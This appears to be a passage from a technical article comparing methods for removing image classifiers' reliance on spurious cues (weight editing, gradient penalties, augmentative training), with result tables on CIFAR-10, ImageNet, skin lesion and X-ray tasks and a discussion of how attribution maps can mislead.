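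M_i = [h_i(x) − h_i(x̃)] × (average of ∂f/∂h_i along the path)

They score each layer by multiplying the overall size of its attributions by the size of C⁻¹k*, then edit the layer with the highest score. They keep the edit if the total drop in accuracy is within a set limit. They repeat both steps until the outputs for x and x̃ are nearly the same.

To justify comparing layers, they argue that the attributions in every layer add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x̃). That isn't true in general, because an inner layer's activations needn't change at an even rate along the path. Suppose an input rises from 0 to 1, an inner layer squares it, and the output squares the result. The output rises by 1, but the formula gives the inner layer a total attribution of 2/3. The score is better seen as a rule of thumb, and a reasonably good one. It picked the best layer for eight of the ten ResNets they tried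 (five ResNet-18s and five ResNet-34s) and for one of the two EfficientNets.

To test the edits, Yang and colleagues put a logo on 50–60% of the training images of one class in ImageNet and one in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The skin lesion test used real coloured patches, which appear only beside benign lesions. The researchers removed the patches by covering them with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph. Each cell below gives the accuracy on images without the cue, followed by how many points higher it is on images with the cue. A large gap means the network relies on the cue.

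| Repair and number of cleaned images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.4, +5.6 | 81.3, +10.4 | 61.5, +26.0 |
| fine-tuning, 10 | 88.2, +11.4 | 64.6, +10.4 | 62.0, +21.0 |
| fine-tuning, 20 | 89.0, +10.7 | 64.6, +10.4 | 53.0, +11.5 |
| projective suppression, 20 | 16.9, +0.2 | 8.3, +2.6 | – |
| augmentative training, 20 | 76.8, +2.6 | 75.7, +6.6 | 54.5, +5.0 |
| editing the final layer, 1 (lesions: 10) | 96.7, +2.2 | 81.3, +6.3 | 60.0, +4.5 |
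| editing chosen layers, 1 (lesions: 10) | 94.3, +1.9 | 81.7, +4.2 | 61.0, +1.5 |
| editing chosen layers, 20 | 94.3, +0.1 | 81.3, +2.1 | – |

Editing chosen layers with a single cleaned image closed more than half of the gap on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on that class's images without the logo hardly changed, but accuracy on the whole test set fell from 94.0% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.0% to 67.5% on ImageNet. The gap isn't enough by itself to judge a method, because the projective method nearly closed it on CIFAR-10 only by making the network fail on most images of the class, with or without the logo.

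Yang and colleagues compared their editing method with a narrow form of fine-tuning, in which they trained one convolutional layer on at most 20 cleaned images, far fewer than the balanced sets people normally use. On Waterbirds, editing with ten images raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%, while fine-tuning with ten reached 63.1%. Retraining the last layer of a larger network on about 500 balanced images had given a much larger gain. Editing is therefore attractive when only a few cleaned images exist, but it doesn't replace retraining on a larger, balanced set.

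The single-image result also depends on the cue. The logo always looks the same, whereas berries differ in colour, number and position. The researchers used ten images for the real patches.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that both sets of test images come from the class associated with the cue. For the lesions, both sets are benign, one with patches and one without. The test therefore doesn't directly measure the dangerous mistake, which is classifying a malignant lesion as benign because the image contains a patch, just as berries can cause pancakes to be classified as waffles.

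Yang and colleagues also report that the method works well against backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in the training data to control a network's predictions.

### Clean maps that hide continued reliance

Once training rewards a clean map, the map is no longer independent evidence that the network ignores the spurious cue. In the five-berry example, every berry's gradient is zero even though the berries together add 2.6 to the waffle score. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is therefore also zero and does nothing to reduce the 2.6. With a single berry, a network could reach the same state by learning a response that rises by 2.6 as the berry goes from invisible to pale red, then stays flat as the red deepens.

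Networks can also learn to produce arbitrary attribution maps. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated a network's maps without changing its predictions, and they conclude that penalties on explanations come with no guarantee. Piland and colleagues similarly trained classifiers to highlight the edges of every image.

Those manipulations were deliberate, but ordinary repairs can leave a similar mismatch. In 2023 experiments, Pahde and colleagues added a line of text to skin lesion photographs of one class. They then fine-tuned only the last dense layers of each network, using a variant of the gradient penalty that uses the predicted class score. For testing, they added the text to all the images.

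| Network and repair | Share of attribution on the text | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, none | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16, gradient penalty | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18, none | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18, gradient penalty | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet, none | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet, gradient penalty | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
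| EfficientNet, augmentative training | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

The repaired VGG-16 has the cleanest map in the table, but the text still makes it misclassify two thirds of the photographs. The penalty worked much better on the ResNet-18, whose map looks slightly worse. Pahde and colleagues suspect the text signal in the VGG-16 was too strong for a repair limited to the last layers.

The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Augmentative training raised accuracy with the text by 49 points, more than the penalty did. Attribution on the text also rose slightly, so an engineer relying on the maps would have rejected the better repair.

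*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found a similarly loose connection on chest X-rays. In the task of detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital, and the test set reversed this pattern. The pneumonia task had the same setup, with the direction from which the X-ray was taken in place of the hospital. Several of the training methods used outlines of the relevant region to discourage the network from using anything outside it. Each cell gives the AUC on the test set, followed by the overlap between the outlined region and the brightest part of an integrated gradients map, where 1 is a perfect match.

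| Training method | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.70, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.05 |
| pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.08 |
| same activations required for shuffled and original images | 0.73, 0.58 | 0.68, 0.02 |
| penalty on the gradient of the score difference | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.49, 0.08 |
| penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.05 |

On the pneumonia task, the method with the best AUC had the worst attribution map. The penalty on the score difference did better than the penalty from Ross and colleagues on both tasks, perhaps because it doesn't weaken when the network's prediction is uncertain.

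These results don't prove that any of the networks used a cue its map didn't show. An X-ray machine can affect brightness across the whole image, including inside the outlined region, where the penalty doesn't apply. Similarly, if someone outlined the whole plate of pancakes as relevant, the penalty would miss the berries, because they would be inside the outline. Viviano and colleagues also tried an artificial task with the cue in a separate corner, where better maps did go with better accuracy. They caution that their samples were small and the differences between training and test sets large.

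It is sensible to keep using these repairs but judge them by the flip rate, the share of paired images whose prediction changes with the cue. If a penalty reduces the berries' share of the attribution from 40% to 5%, but adding berries to 100 new plates still changes 18 predictions, compared with 20 before, the repair has failed even though the map looks better. The test needs new plates and real berries, because adding and removing a direction inside the network tests only that direction. If the flip rate does fall, accuracy on plain waffles, shortcake and the other classes still needs checking. Yang and colleagues' budget for overall accuracy could miss a large drop in one class, because in a classifier of 101 dishes, a 50-point drop for shortcake lowers the average by only half a point.

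### What each repair needs

| Repair | What people must provide | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| gradient penalty | the cue's outline in some of the training images | yes |
| interactive correction | someone to inspect and correct maps during training | yes |
| projective suppression | images labelled as having the cue or not | no |
| augmentative training | the same labels | yes, for the later layers |
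| weight editing | one to twenty pairs of images with and without the cue, and a test set | no, only repeated edits |
| balanced fine-tuning | photographs from every combination of class and cue | yes, often only for the last layer |

Labels are much quicker to provide than outlines, and they work for cues that have no outline. Pahde and colleagues left the gradient penalty out of their 2025 test on X-ray brightness because there was no region to mark. They also reduce the labelling work by ranking unlabelled images by v·a, so that people can start with the images most likely to contain the cue. With this ranking, they found rulers and pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels. Automatic outlines are less reliable. The networks responded mainly to the edge of the black circle, so the outlines left out most of it.

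For the pancakes, new photographs are the best choice because they are easy to take and show the network what batter looks like next to berries. Weight editing makes more sense for something like a hospital's skin lesion classifier, where patients with the right combination of lesion and patch may be rare but someone can clean ten images in an afternoon. Testing any of these repairs requires paired images anyway, so an edit adds little work, as long as the test uses different pairs from the edit.
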